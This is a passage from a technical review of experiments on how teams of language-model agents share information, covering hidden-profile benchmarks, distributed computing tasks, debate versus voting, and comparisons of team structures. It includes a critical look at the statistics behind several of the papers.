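MCP seems to have spread further. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 MCP tools, though that count cannot be compared directly with the 310 Agent Cards, because one MCP server can offer dozens of tools while one card describes a whole agent. Public tools and their download counts can give early signs of what developers are doing, but they only partly cover private and high-stakes uses, and downloads do not measure completed tasks. To learn how often agents exchange findings through either protocol, researchers would need usage records from the companies that run the agents.

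## Experiments: do agents pool what each one knows?

To test whether agents pool their findings, experimenters write the facts themselves and distribute them among the agents. The experimenters can then compare the facts each agent received with what it said, and the team's answer with the one that all the facts support.

Psychologists have tested people this way since 1985, using tasks called hidden profiles. In these tasks, the shared evidence favours a wrong option, but the members' private facts reveal the right one if the group pools them. Human groups often fail because they talk mostly about what everyone already knows. Li and colleagues adapted the design for language models in HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks.

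### The evacuation task

In one task, four agents play the leaders of a mountain village who must choose where to evacuate. All four know the same seven facts. A bridge leads to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill. West City has hotels with supplies, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and North Hill has only a school without much privacy. A mudslide has also blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes North Hill look like the worst choice.

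Each agent also has one private fact:

| Agents | Their private facts | What the two facts show together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The river is just below the bridge. A dam upstream is about to release water. | The bridge to West City will flood |
| 3 and 4 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel. A massive fire is blocking the truck. | The fire has closed the way to East Town |

North Hill is the right answer because nothing blocks its driveway. No agent can work this out alone. The agent that knows about the fire, for instance, doesn't know that the truck was on its way to the tunnel.

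The agents vote, take turns discussing the choice, and vote again. Nobody tells them that they hold different facts, and their instructions limit each reply to one or two sentences. Li and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of agents that vote for the right option. For comparison, they give agents all the facts and have them vote without discussion.

The experiment covered 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, with ten discussions per task. Teams averaged 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. No model scored above 22% before discussion, so talking helped, but usually not much. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with 67.1% in a team and 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that did well with all the facts did not reliably do well in teams. For example, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower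 in a team than with all the facts.

The transcripts suggest that weak discussions failed because agents settled on East Town before anyone had raised the facts against it. The most successful models were more likely to say that another agent's point was new to them and to ask for missing facts.

### More rounds, more agents, more dissent

Li and colleagues tested whether longer discussions help, using GPT-4.1 on the three tasks they had written by hand. Accuracy rose from 10.8% after 5 rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. They suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but with only three tasks, the drop could easily be due to chance. At every length tested, accuracy stayed far below the 73.3% that GPT-4.1 reached when given all the facts.

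Larger teams generally did worse. Teams of three got 51.4% right, teams of four 32.1% and teams of seven only 2.3%, though teams of six (28.3%) beat teams of five (18.0%). However, teams of different sizes worked on different tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four. Every extra agent also brought at least one more private fact that the team had to uncover, so larger teams faced harder tasks.

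Telling some agents to disagree had very different effects on different models. With one dissenter in a team of four, accuracy on the three tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2% for GPT-4.1, but fell from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini-2.5-Flash already pooled its facts well on these tasks, so an agent that objected to everything mostly hindered the team.

People also find these tasks hard. Li and colleagues gave the same three tasks to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for 15 minutes and could earn up to two dollars for correct answers.

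| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was better than people at drawing the conclusion from complete information but worse at pooling it. This comparison involves only three tasks, and the people had a financial incentive.

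### Locating the fault

To find out whether agents fail to share their facts or fail to use them, Li and colleagues made every agent put everything it knew into its first message. They also tried adding a "secretary", an agent that summarised in each round what the others had disclosed, and a structured discussion. They ran these tests on 18 of the 65 tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
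|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured discussion | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once the agents had shared their facts, both models nearly always found the answer, so the failure to share was the main problem on these tasks. But forcing agents to disclose everything is only practical when each has a handful of facts. An agent with 50,000 sensor readings has to choose which ones to share.

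The structured discussion leaves that choice to the agents. It has these steps:

1. Each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision, and gives one reason why the current favourite may be wrong.
2. The agents do this a second time.
3. Each agent summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain.
4. The agents vote.

This procedure takes only two rounds of discussion and doesn't tell the agents that their facts differ. The request for a reason against the favourite probably helps a great deal. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write new hidden-profile tasks, they told it that the private facts must together rule out the misleading option, so an agent looking for a reason against that option will tend to come up with its private fact. This would work well in the payment case, where the dead fans are evidence against blaming the new software. But if an agent's private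 finding supports the favourite, the procedure gives the agent less encouragement to share it, and the team may abandon a correct answer.

GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks. Li and colleagues chose these from 200 of its drafts, keeping those on which GPT-4.1 agents got at least 80% right with all the facts and at most 20% without the other agents' facts. This guarantees a large gap between the two conditions for GPT-4.1, but the selection didn't use results from after discussion, so the filter alone can't explain why teams failed to close the gap. The method produces one narrow type of puzzle, with a few short facts, a single right answer and no irrelevant private information.

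The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In the tests of the repairs, GPT-4.1 started from 3.7%, although it had scored 32.1% on the benchmark's four-agent tasks overall. Gemini-2.5-Flash started from 17.3%, compared with 55.0% on the full benchmark. Fifteen of the 18 tasks were a random sample, so they are unlikely to have been this much harder for both models by chance. Measured against the full benchmark, the structured discussion gained about 48 points for GPT-4.1 and 18 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which would still be useful but much smaller than the gains in the table.

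### Teams that have to calculate

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of agents on 30 computing problems. Each agent receives an equal share of the data, such as part of a long list of numbers, and must submit the answer for the whole dataset. The problems fall into three levels by how much the agents must communicate. The last column gives the share of correct answers for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models tested.

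| Level | Example | Who needs to talk to whom | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Find the largest number | Everyone reports to one agent | 62.0% |
| II | Compute running totals | Each agent passes a total to the next | 35.1% |
| III | Sort the whole list | Any agent may need data from any other | 11.7% |

The teams had 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 members and up to 100 rounds. Depending on the run, the agents sent direct messages, broadcast to everyone or used shared files. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 36.9%, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B 8.2%. No channel was best for every model. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best with broadcasts (40.4%) and worst with shared files (31.5%), while GPT-OSS-120B did best with direct messages (20.3%) and worst with broadcasts (14.4%). Because Liu and colleagues ran each combination only once, small differences between channels mean little.

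On the hardest level, accuracy fell to zero with 50 agents. But each agent always held the same amount of data, so a team of 50 had to process 25 times as much as a team of two. A single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data struggled with the larger problems too:

| Level III, GPT-OSS-120B | Data for 2 agents | Data for 10 agents | Data for 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the data | 80.0% | 60.0% | 26.7% |
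| Team | 41.0% | 9.0% | 0% |

Splitting the data lowered the score by 39 points even with two agents. On the 50-agent version, a single agent with all the data failed nearly three times out of four, so the team's score of zero reflects the size of the problem as well as the difficulty of coordinating.

### Did the agents have enough information?

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often gather enough information but can't combine it. Much of their evidence is that agents score higher on partial credit than on exact correctness. On level I, DeepSeek-V3.1 earned 88.0% in partial credit, but only 62.0% of its answers were correct. They infer that the agents together held nearly all the information they needed.

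But partial credit measures how close an answer is to the right one, and an agent can get close with much of the data missing. On level I, an answer counts if it is within a set tolerance. Suppose five agents each hold 100 random numbers between 0 and 100, and they need the average of all 500. An agent that hears from only one other agent can average 200 of the numbers, and its result will usually be within about two points of the right one. On level III, the score depends on how much of the answer is in the right order. In a team of two, an agent that sorts only its own numbers has half of the final list in the right order without reading any messages.

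The message logs are better evidence, and they partly support the opposite conclusion. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs, of which 148 failed. In 112 of the failures, about three-quarters, at least one agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others. In 86 failures, an agent had received all the data and still got the answer wrong. Both problems occurred in 45 runs, so in the other 41 an agent miscalculated even though none had answered too early. Agents do fail to combine the information they have, but answering with incomplete information was more common.

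Many agents stopped collecting data from the others too soon. In one run, 100 agents had to compute a checksum, a number that depends on every piece of the data. One agent submitted its answer after hearing from 28 of the 100, and gave 208 instead of 114. DeepSeek-V3.1 got only 6.1% of checksum answers right, but 99.6% when the task was to find whether a pattern appeared anywhere in the data. In that task, one positive report is enough to answer correctly, even if most agents haven't reported. The checksum is also harder to calculate, so stopping early can't explain the whole difference.

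### Sharing or combining?

Li and colleagues therefore mainly blame the agents' failure to share information, while Liu and colleagues mainly blame their failure to combine it. One difference between the experiments is that only the computing teams know the data are split. They are told in their instructions how many agents there are and that no agent has enough information to solve the task alone.

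Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that the information was split among them, and accuracy on their three hand-written HiddenBench tasks rose from 23.3% to 36.7%. When they explicitly told the agents to share everything, it rose to 46.7%. The limit of one or two sentences per reply may have restricted how much the agents shared, because each had eight facts in the evacuation task. Still, most of the failures remained, so knowing about the split explains only part of the difference.

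The type of work probably explains more. In the evacuation task, the hard part is recognising which of eight facts the others need. Once the agents have shared all the facts, they only have to rule out two of three options. In the computing tasks, every agent's data matter, so the agents have little to select, but they must collect up to a hundred contributions and calculate with them exactly.

The results for single agents given all the evidence support this. On HiddenBench, these agents were right about four times out of five. On the largest sorting and graph problems, a single agent usually failed, so most teams would have failed on them even with better sharing. On the smallest of these problems, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80% of the time alone and 41% in pairs, so at that size most of the pairs' failures came from dividing the data. In Chu and Shen's tests, failures also occurred at both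 the sending and the receiving end, depending on the task and the model.

In both accounts, agents misjudge whether they know enough to decide. HiddenBench agents often agree before the private facts have come up, and computing agents submit answers before the data have arrived. Liu and colleagues found that an extra planning round, before the agents exchanged any data, raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 39.9% to 47.2% on level II and from 11.5% to 17.8% on level III with direct messages. Nobody has yet combined their computing tasks with forced disclosure, which would distinguish errors caused by missing data from those caused by bad arithmetic more clearly than the logs do.

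### When agents mean different things

Even a fact that arrives in full is useless if the receiver misreads it. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *The Collaboration Gap*, using the maze game that Shi and colleagues later adapted. Two agents each see about half of the map and must agree on every move, but nobody tells them how to describe positions or format their messages.

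The study tested 32 models in three ways: alone with the whole map, alone with both half-maps, and in pairs where each agent had one half-map. The second condition tests whether a model can combine the halves. About a third of the models did clearly worse with two half-maps than with one whole map. Nearly all of the models, including many that were close to perfect alone, did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. Davidson and colleagues call this drop the collaboration gap.

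In one exchange between two copies of Grok-3, one agent gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row, so the cell one called (1,2) was (2,1) to the other. Neither agent noticed, because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order.

Establishing this kind of common understanding is called grounding. Stronger models often did it in their opening message. OpenAI's o3 specified a coordinate system, described what it could see, and asked for the missing cells. GPT-4.1-mini explained its symbols but not its coordinates. The pair therefore did better when o3 spoke first, scoring 0.77 on a scale from 0 (no progress) to 1 (goal reached), compared with 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini spoke first. When GPT-4.1-mini began, o3 partly copied its partner's less careful style.

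Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the opening message before a weaker model took over. This improved the results substantially, although o3 had seen just half the map and couldn't have revealed the route. Bringing o3 in later helped less the longer two weak models had already been talking. A team with a known task could use even less compute by writing the conventions into the protocol, which is much of what the `ontology` field in FIPA-ACL was for.

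Newer models can have the same problem, as GPT-5.4-nano did when it exchanged full messages in the maze tests by Shi and colleagues.

Agents can also understand each other's facts and still fail to make a plan together. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents buy materials from a common supply for private projects. For example, three units of wood and two of stone might earn one agent 50 points. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then buy at the same time. If their combined order for any material exceeds the supply, both get nothing. Each game has four rounds.

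The experiment covered 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Yao and colleagues used only situations that all three models could solve alone with full information. In some, the agents' interests conflicted, while in others both agents could get their best result at once. Even in these compatible games, the agents found the best joint purchase in only 70.2% of rounds, though this was well above the 39.7% they reached without any messages.

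Some agents stuck to an early proposal or split the supply equally when another division would have earned both of them more. Others lost track of what they had agreed. Experience with a partner helped GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash on average, but it could also lead agents to repeat a poor plan. In compatible games where a better purchase was available, Qwen 3.5 Flash repeated its previous purchase in 31 of 51 cases with the same partner, compared with 5 of 24 cases when one agent's memory of earlier rounds had been erased. Yao and colleagues also tested the agents under full transparency and conclude that missing information alone does not explain the failures.

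### Steering the discussion

A controller can watch the discussion and prompt agents for what seems to be missing. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, built one that doesn't answer the question itself. After every message, each agent states a probability for each option. The controller combines these with an assessment of the latest message into one score:

$$J = \alpha_H H + \alpha_D D + \alpha_R R - \alpha_G G + \alpha_C C + \alpha_P P$$

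$H$ is the group's uncertainty and $D$ is the disagreement between agents. $R$ measures how much the latest message repeats, $G$ measures how much relevant new evidence it adds, and $C$ is the discussion's length so far. $P$ penalizes premature consensus and applies when the group becomes more than 70% confident early on without much recent evidence. The $\alpha$ values are fixed weights, and a lower score is better.

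The simplest version of the controller uses fixed rules to choose among four requests:

| Request | When the controller makes it | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question the leading answer | Confidence is high but recent evidence is weak | The agent that disagrees most with the group |
| Explain a disagreement | The agents' probabilities differ widely | The agent that disagrees most with the group |
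| Give a relevant fact that nobody has shared | Recent messages add little | The agent that has spoken least |
| Briefly give the facts that best separate the options | None of the above | The agent that has spoken least |

Babu and colleagues tested 15 models on all 65 HiddenBench tasks. Teams that took turns without a controller got 28.5% right, agents given all the facts without discussion got 73.1%, and teams with the rule-based controller got 84.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, got 43.1% by taking turns, 95.4% with all the facts, and 100% with the controller. So at least one newer model still had trouble pooling information without a controller, and simple rules could fix this. None of the experiments in this section tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't show how much of the gap remains for those models.

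The controlled teams' lead over agents with all the facts doesn't show that splitting up information is useful in itself, because the agents with all the facts voted straight away, while the controlled teams could reason over many messages. On a second set of tasks, about planning group travel, even teams without a controller (49.8%) beat agents with all the facts (36.6%), and teams with the best controller reached 66.8%.

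Much of the benefit seems to come from requesting facts from agents who have said little. When Babu and colleagues removed one request at a time, accuracy fell most without this one. The requests also partly reveal how the task is set up, since an agent asked for a fact that nobody has shared can infer that such facts may exist.

A more elaborate version comes with a statistical guarantee. Before each message, the system tries every request from the same point in the discussion to see which leads to the lowest $J$. If the controller's choice does worse than the best by more than a set threshold, the system replaces it. The threshold is set from earlier discussions so that the controller's choice will fall within it with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee holds for one round at a time and only if the new discussions resemble the earlier ones. It concerns only $J$, so a team can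 satisfy it and still give the wrong answer. With four agents, trying four requests takes at least 20 replies (four messages and sixteen sets of probabilities) for every message that enters the discussion.

### Messages that divide the work

Sometimes an agent needs to know only what its partner's information implies for the next step. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents in Minecraft. In one task, agent A knows that a customer has ordered a crafting table, and only agent B knows which of them has to make it. A should hand over planks if B has to make the table, and the finished table if A has to.

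In the GenCoord protocol, agent A sends agent B a short list of its own steps and the steps it wants B to take. For example, A might propose to deliver planks and ask B to make the table and put it in the customer's chest. B accepts, refuses or suggests another division of work, in which case A revises its plan. A program checks that the two lists fit together before the agents start, and later checks in the game whether each agent did its part.

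With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, this worked in all 768 trials, but ordinary dialogue also worked in 766, so the protocol had almost no failures to fix. It did reduce the average output from 276 tokens to 100 and the average time to reach agreement from 6.2 seconds to 4.3. The task is much easier than a hidden profile, with two agents, two possible divisions of work, and four worked examples in the instructions. Agents can evidently handle split information well when they know what kind of fact is missing and who has it.

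Zhu and colleagues also trained a very small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to use three message formats. It succeeded in all 128 trials with each format. Agreement took a median of 2.3 seconds with the compact lists and 7.1 seconds with free text. Putting the same fields in JSON, a common data format with a written label for every field, saved no time over free text. Agreement again took a median of 7.1 seconds, because the JSON messages needed about as many tokens.

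Planning further ahead reduced failures. On types of task the small model had not seen in training, agents succeeded 98.1% of the time when they agreed on several steps at once, compared with 91.3% when they agreed on one step at a time. Agreeing on several steps at once also took about a third fewer decisions. The Minecraft worlds didn't change on their own during these tests, so the agents never had to abandon a long plan because of new information.

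The program checks separately whether the agents kept their agreement and whether they met the task's original requirements. In one test, Zhu and colleagues replaced B's reply with one that implied the wrong division of work. The agents reached an agreement in 403 of 480 trials, and in all 403 they kept it and delivered the product to the right place. But the wrong agent had made the product, so none of the trials met the original requirements.

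## Experiments: which team structure helps on which task

In a hidden profile, agents have to talk because each holds facts that the others cannot get. In many other tasks, any agent could look up any fact, and agents have different findings only because they looked in different places. A single agent could do all the work in these tasks, so a team is worthwhile only if it does better than one agent would. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when teams do better. The 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one team structure and one of six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

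### Five structures

All agents had the same tools, so the main difference between the structures was who could write to whom. The table describes each structure for three agents, A, B and C. A turn is one cycle of reasoning and response.

| Structure | Message paths | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single | None. One agent does everything | 7.2 |
| Independent | A, B and C work alone. Each sends its result to a final step that merges them, and hears nothing back | 11.4 (+58%) |
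| Centralised | An orchestrator writes to A, B and C, and each replies only to the orchestrator | 27.7 (+285%) |
| Decentralised | A, B and C all write to one another for up to three rounds, then settle on an answer | 26.1 (+263%) |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised team, but A, B and C can also send one another some messages | 44.3 (+515%) |

In the payment case, the location of db-2 would reach the hardware agent directly in a decentralised team. In a centralised team it would arrive only if the orchestrator passed it on, and in an independent team it would never arrive.

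### Results

The table shows the average share of tasks completed. The hybrid usually did about as well as the other two structures that use messages, so the table leaves it out.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analysing company finances | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Combining facts from many web pages | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
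| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| PlanCraft | Planning how to craft an item in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% | 32% |

Kim and colleagues report their results as relative changes. The centralised team gained 80.8% on financial analysis, the independent team lost 70.0% on PlanCraft, and peer exchange brought a 9.2% gain on web search, which is a difference of only three percentage points.

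They attribute the contrast between finance and PlanCraft to whether the steps depend on each other. In finance, one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. In PlanCraft, every step changes the stock of materials, so an agent planning the fourth step needs to know exactly what the first three used up.

The independent teams, which exchange no messages, show how much of the gain comes from communication. On financial analysis, they went from 35% to 55%, so most of the improvement came from having several agents at work. Messages added another six to eight points. Communicating teams did better than independent ones on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench, but often this only made up for what the team had lost compared with a single agent.

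### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues say their comparison used equal budgets, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but their settings do not fit this description well. A single agent could take at most 10 steps per task, while three peers could take 27 in total (three rounds of three steps each) and an orchestrator's three subagents could take 45 in total. In the first version of the paper, the single agent also had about three times as many successes per token as the centralised team. Their overall success rates were almost identical (46.6% and 46.3%), so the team must have used about three times as many tokens.

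The overhead figures of 58% to 515% count turns, which can be long or short, so they don't measure how much computation the teams used. Some of the gain on financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation. Tran and Kiela note that Anthropic attributes much of the advantage of its multi-agent research system to extra computation. The losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, since extra turns should have helped the teams.

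### Do teams multiply errors?

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and that an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. They attribute the reduction to the orchestrator checking its subagents' work before combining it. The agents made these errors themselves, rather than an experimenter planting them.

In the first version, Kim and colleagues defined the figure as the team's probability of failure divided by the single agent's. But single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would reach only 1.9. The ratio is 1.2 for independent teams, which failed 63.0% of the time, and 1.0 for centralised teams. In the revised version, Kim and colleagues call 17.2 and 4.4 "trace-level" figures, meaning they refer to errors in the record of the agents' work. For whole tasks, they now give ratios of 1.1 to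 1.3.

Even if the figures count errors made along the way, they are hard to reconcile with others in the first version, where teams whose agents could check one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and independent teams made 4.6% more. In the revised analysis, error amplification also has no significant effect on performance (p = 0.658). Its effect seems to vary with how well a single agent does on the task (p = 0.030), but this is not among the three results that survive a correction for testing 19 hypotheses. So the study supports the claim that independent teams do somewhat worse, but not that they fail 17 times as often.

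The breakdown by type of error in the first version is more informative about communication. Single agents failed to use a fact they had already established in 15.8–25.2% of cases. The rate was 24.1% for independent teams, 11.2% for decentralised teams and 8.3% for centralised ones. Hybrid teams had the most trouble with coordination, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams, which use only an orchestrator.

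### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents stops paying off once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They derive this from a regression, a formula that estimates how much each measured feature contributes to the result. In the first version, three of its terms contain the number of agents $n$. Kim and colleagues leave out a small one, for overlap between the agents' work, and calculate the threshold from the other two:

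$$P = \dots + 0.063\,\log(1+n) - 0.408\,P_S\,\log(1+n)$$

$P$ is the predicted performance and $P_S$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. Going by these two terms alone, adding agents helps when $0.063 - 0.408\,P_S$ is positive, which means when $P_S$ is below 0.154. The paper converts this threshold to a success rate of about 45%, which is close to the single agents' average.

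The statistical support for this rule is weak. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. Once Kim and colleagues allow for this, the term that combines the single agent's score with the number of agents is no longer significant (p = 0.105). They still call the rule their most robust finding, but the p-value they cite, 0.004, is for the single agent's score alone. It shows only that this score helps predict how other structures will do.

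Their results for individual models are better evidence. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, they give scores for nine models, each working alone and in all four team structures. Sorting these 72 team results by how well the same model did alone gives a clear pattern:

| Single agent's score | Team did better | Same | Team did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 23 | 6 | 7 |
| 45% or higher | 1 | 1 | 34 |

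GPT-5 nano, for example, fixed 5% of the bugs alone and 25–35% in teams, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 30–55%. Chance explains part of this pattern, because each score rests on only 20 tasks and a model that happened to do well alone will tend to look worse in a team. But chance alone is unlikely to produce such a one-sided result. The direction of the effect is much more certain than the exact single-agent score above which teams stop helping. On WorkBench, peer exchange still helped slightly although single agents already scored 63%.

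### What changed between the versions

| | First version (December 2025) | Revised version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| Variance explained in cross-validation | 51.3% | 37.3% |
| Error amplification | Harmful on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007) | No significant effect |
| Inefficient teams do worse on tasks with many tools | p < 0.001 | p = 0.205 after allowing for similarity within benchmarks |
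| Weak Claude orchestrator with strong subagents, compared with an all-strong team | 31% better | One percentage point worse |

In cross-validation, which fits a formula to part of the data and tests it on the rest, the revised formula explains about 37% of the variation in performance. A simpler formula without any measures of coordination explains 36.0%, so knowing a team's overhead, redundancy and error amplification improves the prediction very little.

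Kim and colleagues report that the formula picks the best structure in 87% of held-out cases, which come from the same benchmarks they used to build it. They also tried it on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It picked the hybrid for all three, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time. Peer exchange had no consistent advantage over an orchestrator with these models. It scored the same with GPT-5.2, six points higher with Gemini 3 Pro and eight points lower with Gemini 3 Flash.

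Their advice to keep teams to three or four agents is also doubtful. They base it on a curve in which turns grow faster than the number of agents, but they fitted that curve to averages for different team structures, so it mixes the effects of size and structure. When they varied size directly, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, though total token use kept rising. Token use doesn't measure quality, but this result is another reason not to treat four as a general limit.

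### Debate: same evidence, different arguments

In a debate, all agents hold the same evidence and can exchange only answers and arguments. The usual procedure comes from a 2023 paper by Du and colleagues. Each agent answers a question, reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, and revises its own answer over several rounds. A majority vote then decides the final answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) recounts that the procedure improved results on arithmetic and reasoning tests, and that many researchers built on it.

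But a debating team both gives several answers and discusses them, and either could explain the improvement. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two in *Debate or Vote* by also counting five agents' votes before any discussion. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two small models. In the debates, every agent read all the others' answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
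| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting without debate did best for both models. For Qwen, the whole lead comes from a test of simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods scored almost the same (73.2% and 73.4%). For Llama, voting still leads by about 2.5 points when the arithmetic test is excluded.

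Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent's belief resembles an urn of coloured balls. Suppose an agent has six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It hears the answer of another agent with the same beliefs and adds a ball of that colour. The expected share of balls for the right answer is then

$$0.6 \times \frac{7}{11} + 0.4 \times \frac{6}{11} = 0.6$$

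The conversation makes some agents more accurate and others less, but the average stays the same. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. Voting does raise accuracy. If five agents choose independently between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time.

The model assumes that agents count the answers they hear and ignore the reasons. An agent that recognised a flaw in its own calculation would break this assumption, so the model cannot show that good arguments are useless. In the experiments, however, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, so the small models apparently gained little from one another's reasoning. Making agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to 75.2%, still below voting alone. Debate did slightly better than voting on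 medical questions when the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist (84.2% against 82.4%).

Wynn and colleagues tested teams of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared the accuracy of the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate for ten combinations of models on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. A team without GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop, from 40% to 28% on general-knowledge questions. Accuracy for a team of three copies of GPT-4o-mini changed by less than a percentage point on each benchmark.

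Agents often gave up a right answer after reading another agent's reasoning for a wrong one. The prompt may have encouraged this by presenting the other agents' reasoning as advice and asking for "an updated answer". Some mixed teams benefited on school mathematics, where an agent can check each step of a solution. On common-sense questions, an agent may have little to judge by except how plausible the other answer sounds.

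### Teams with the same thinking budget

Debates also use more computation than single answers. Tran and Kiela controlled for this by giving single agents and teams the same maximum number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. They used questions that require several linked facts, and tested Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Their five team designs included debate and a relay, in which a planner splits the question into steps and each agent passes its result to the next. The table shows average accuracy.

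| Maximum thinking tokens | Single agent | Relay | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, none of the designs can do much useful reasoning. At 1,000 the single agent leads clearly, but at 10,000 debate has almost caught up, so the evidence for the single agent's advantage is stronger against relays than against debate. The budgets were only upper limits, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much visible reasoning in a relay as alone.

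At 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 of the harder questions right only when working alone and 72 right only in a relay. The reasoning records show that the relay considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the model did alone, and that it sometimes drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the relay's reasoning but not in its final answer.

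Relays overtook the single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the input with random tokens or blanks. Deleting text or adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics did not have this effect. They tested only one model, with a budget of 1,000 tokens.

### When communication pays

We can infer little from the debate results about teams whose agents hold different evidence. On HiddenBench, a vote without discussion would usually have failed, because the agents needed one another's facts. Whether agents hold different evidence is the best predictor of whether they should talk.

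| Communication is more likely to pay if… | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hold different facts and cannot look up one another's | Hidden profiles, where full disclosure raised accuracy above 90% | Strong, though mostly from artificial tasks |
| The work splits into parts that can run in parallel | Large gains on financial analysis and large losses on PlanCraft | Moderate, because each result comes from one benchmark |
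| A single agent usually fails | 23 of 36 team results better below 45%, and only 1 of 36 above | Moderate for the direction, weak for the threshold |
| The input is badly corrupted | Relays overtook a single agent | Weak, with one model |
| The task involves few tools | The regression by Kim and colleagues | Very weak, because the effect is not significant across benchmarks |

The most useful of these features for choosing a structure is probably how easily a task splits into parallel parts, but Kim and colleagues did not measure it independently of the results. Their complexity score for each benchmark is nearly the same for the two extreme cases (0.407 for Finance Agent and 0.419 for PlanCraft). They also calibrated it partly on how well teams had done, so it cannot serve as an independent predictor. A proper test would rate new tasks for divisibility before any team attempts them, then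 compare the ratings with the results.

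## Experiments: passing internal model states instead of text

The teams of agents in the previous section all communicated in text. Agents can also exchange a model's internal numerical states, a method researchers call latent communication.

The idea is older than today's language models. In 2016, Foerster and co-authors and, separately, Sukhbaatar and co-authors trained teams of neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. The agents could send one another numbers with no preset meaning, and training strengthened whatever signals raised the reward. For example, one agent might learn to send a high number whenever it saw an obstacle, and another to turn whenever it received one. An agent that did not take part in the training cannot interpret such a code. Most current methods instead reuse numbers that a language model already produces when it reads.

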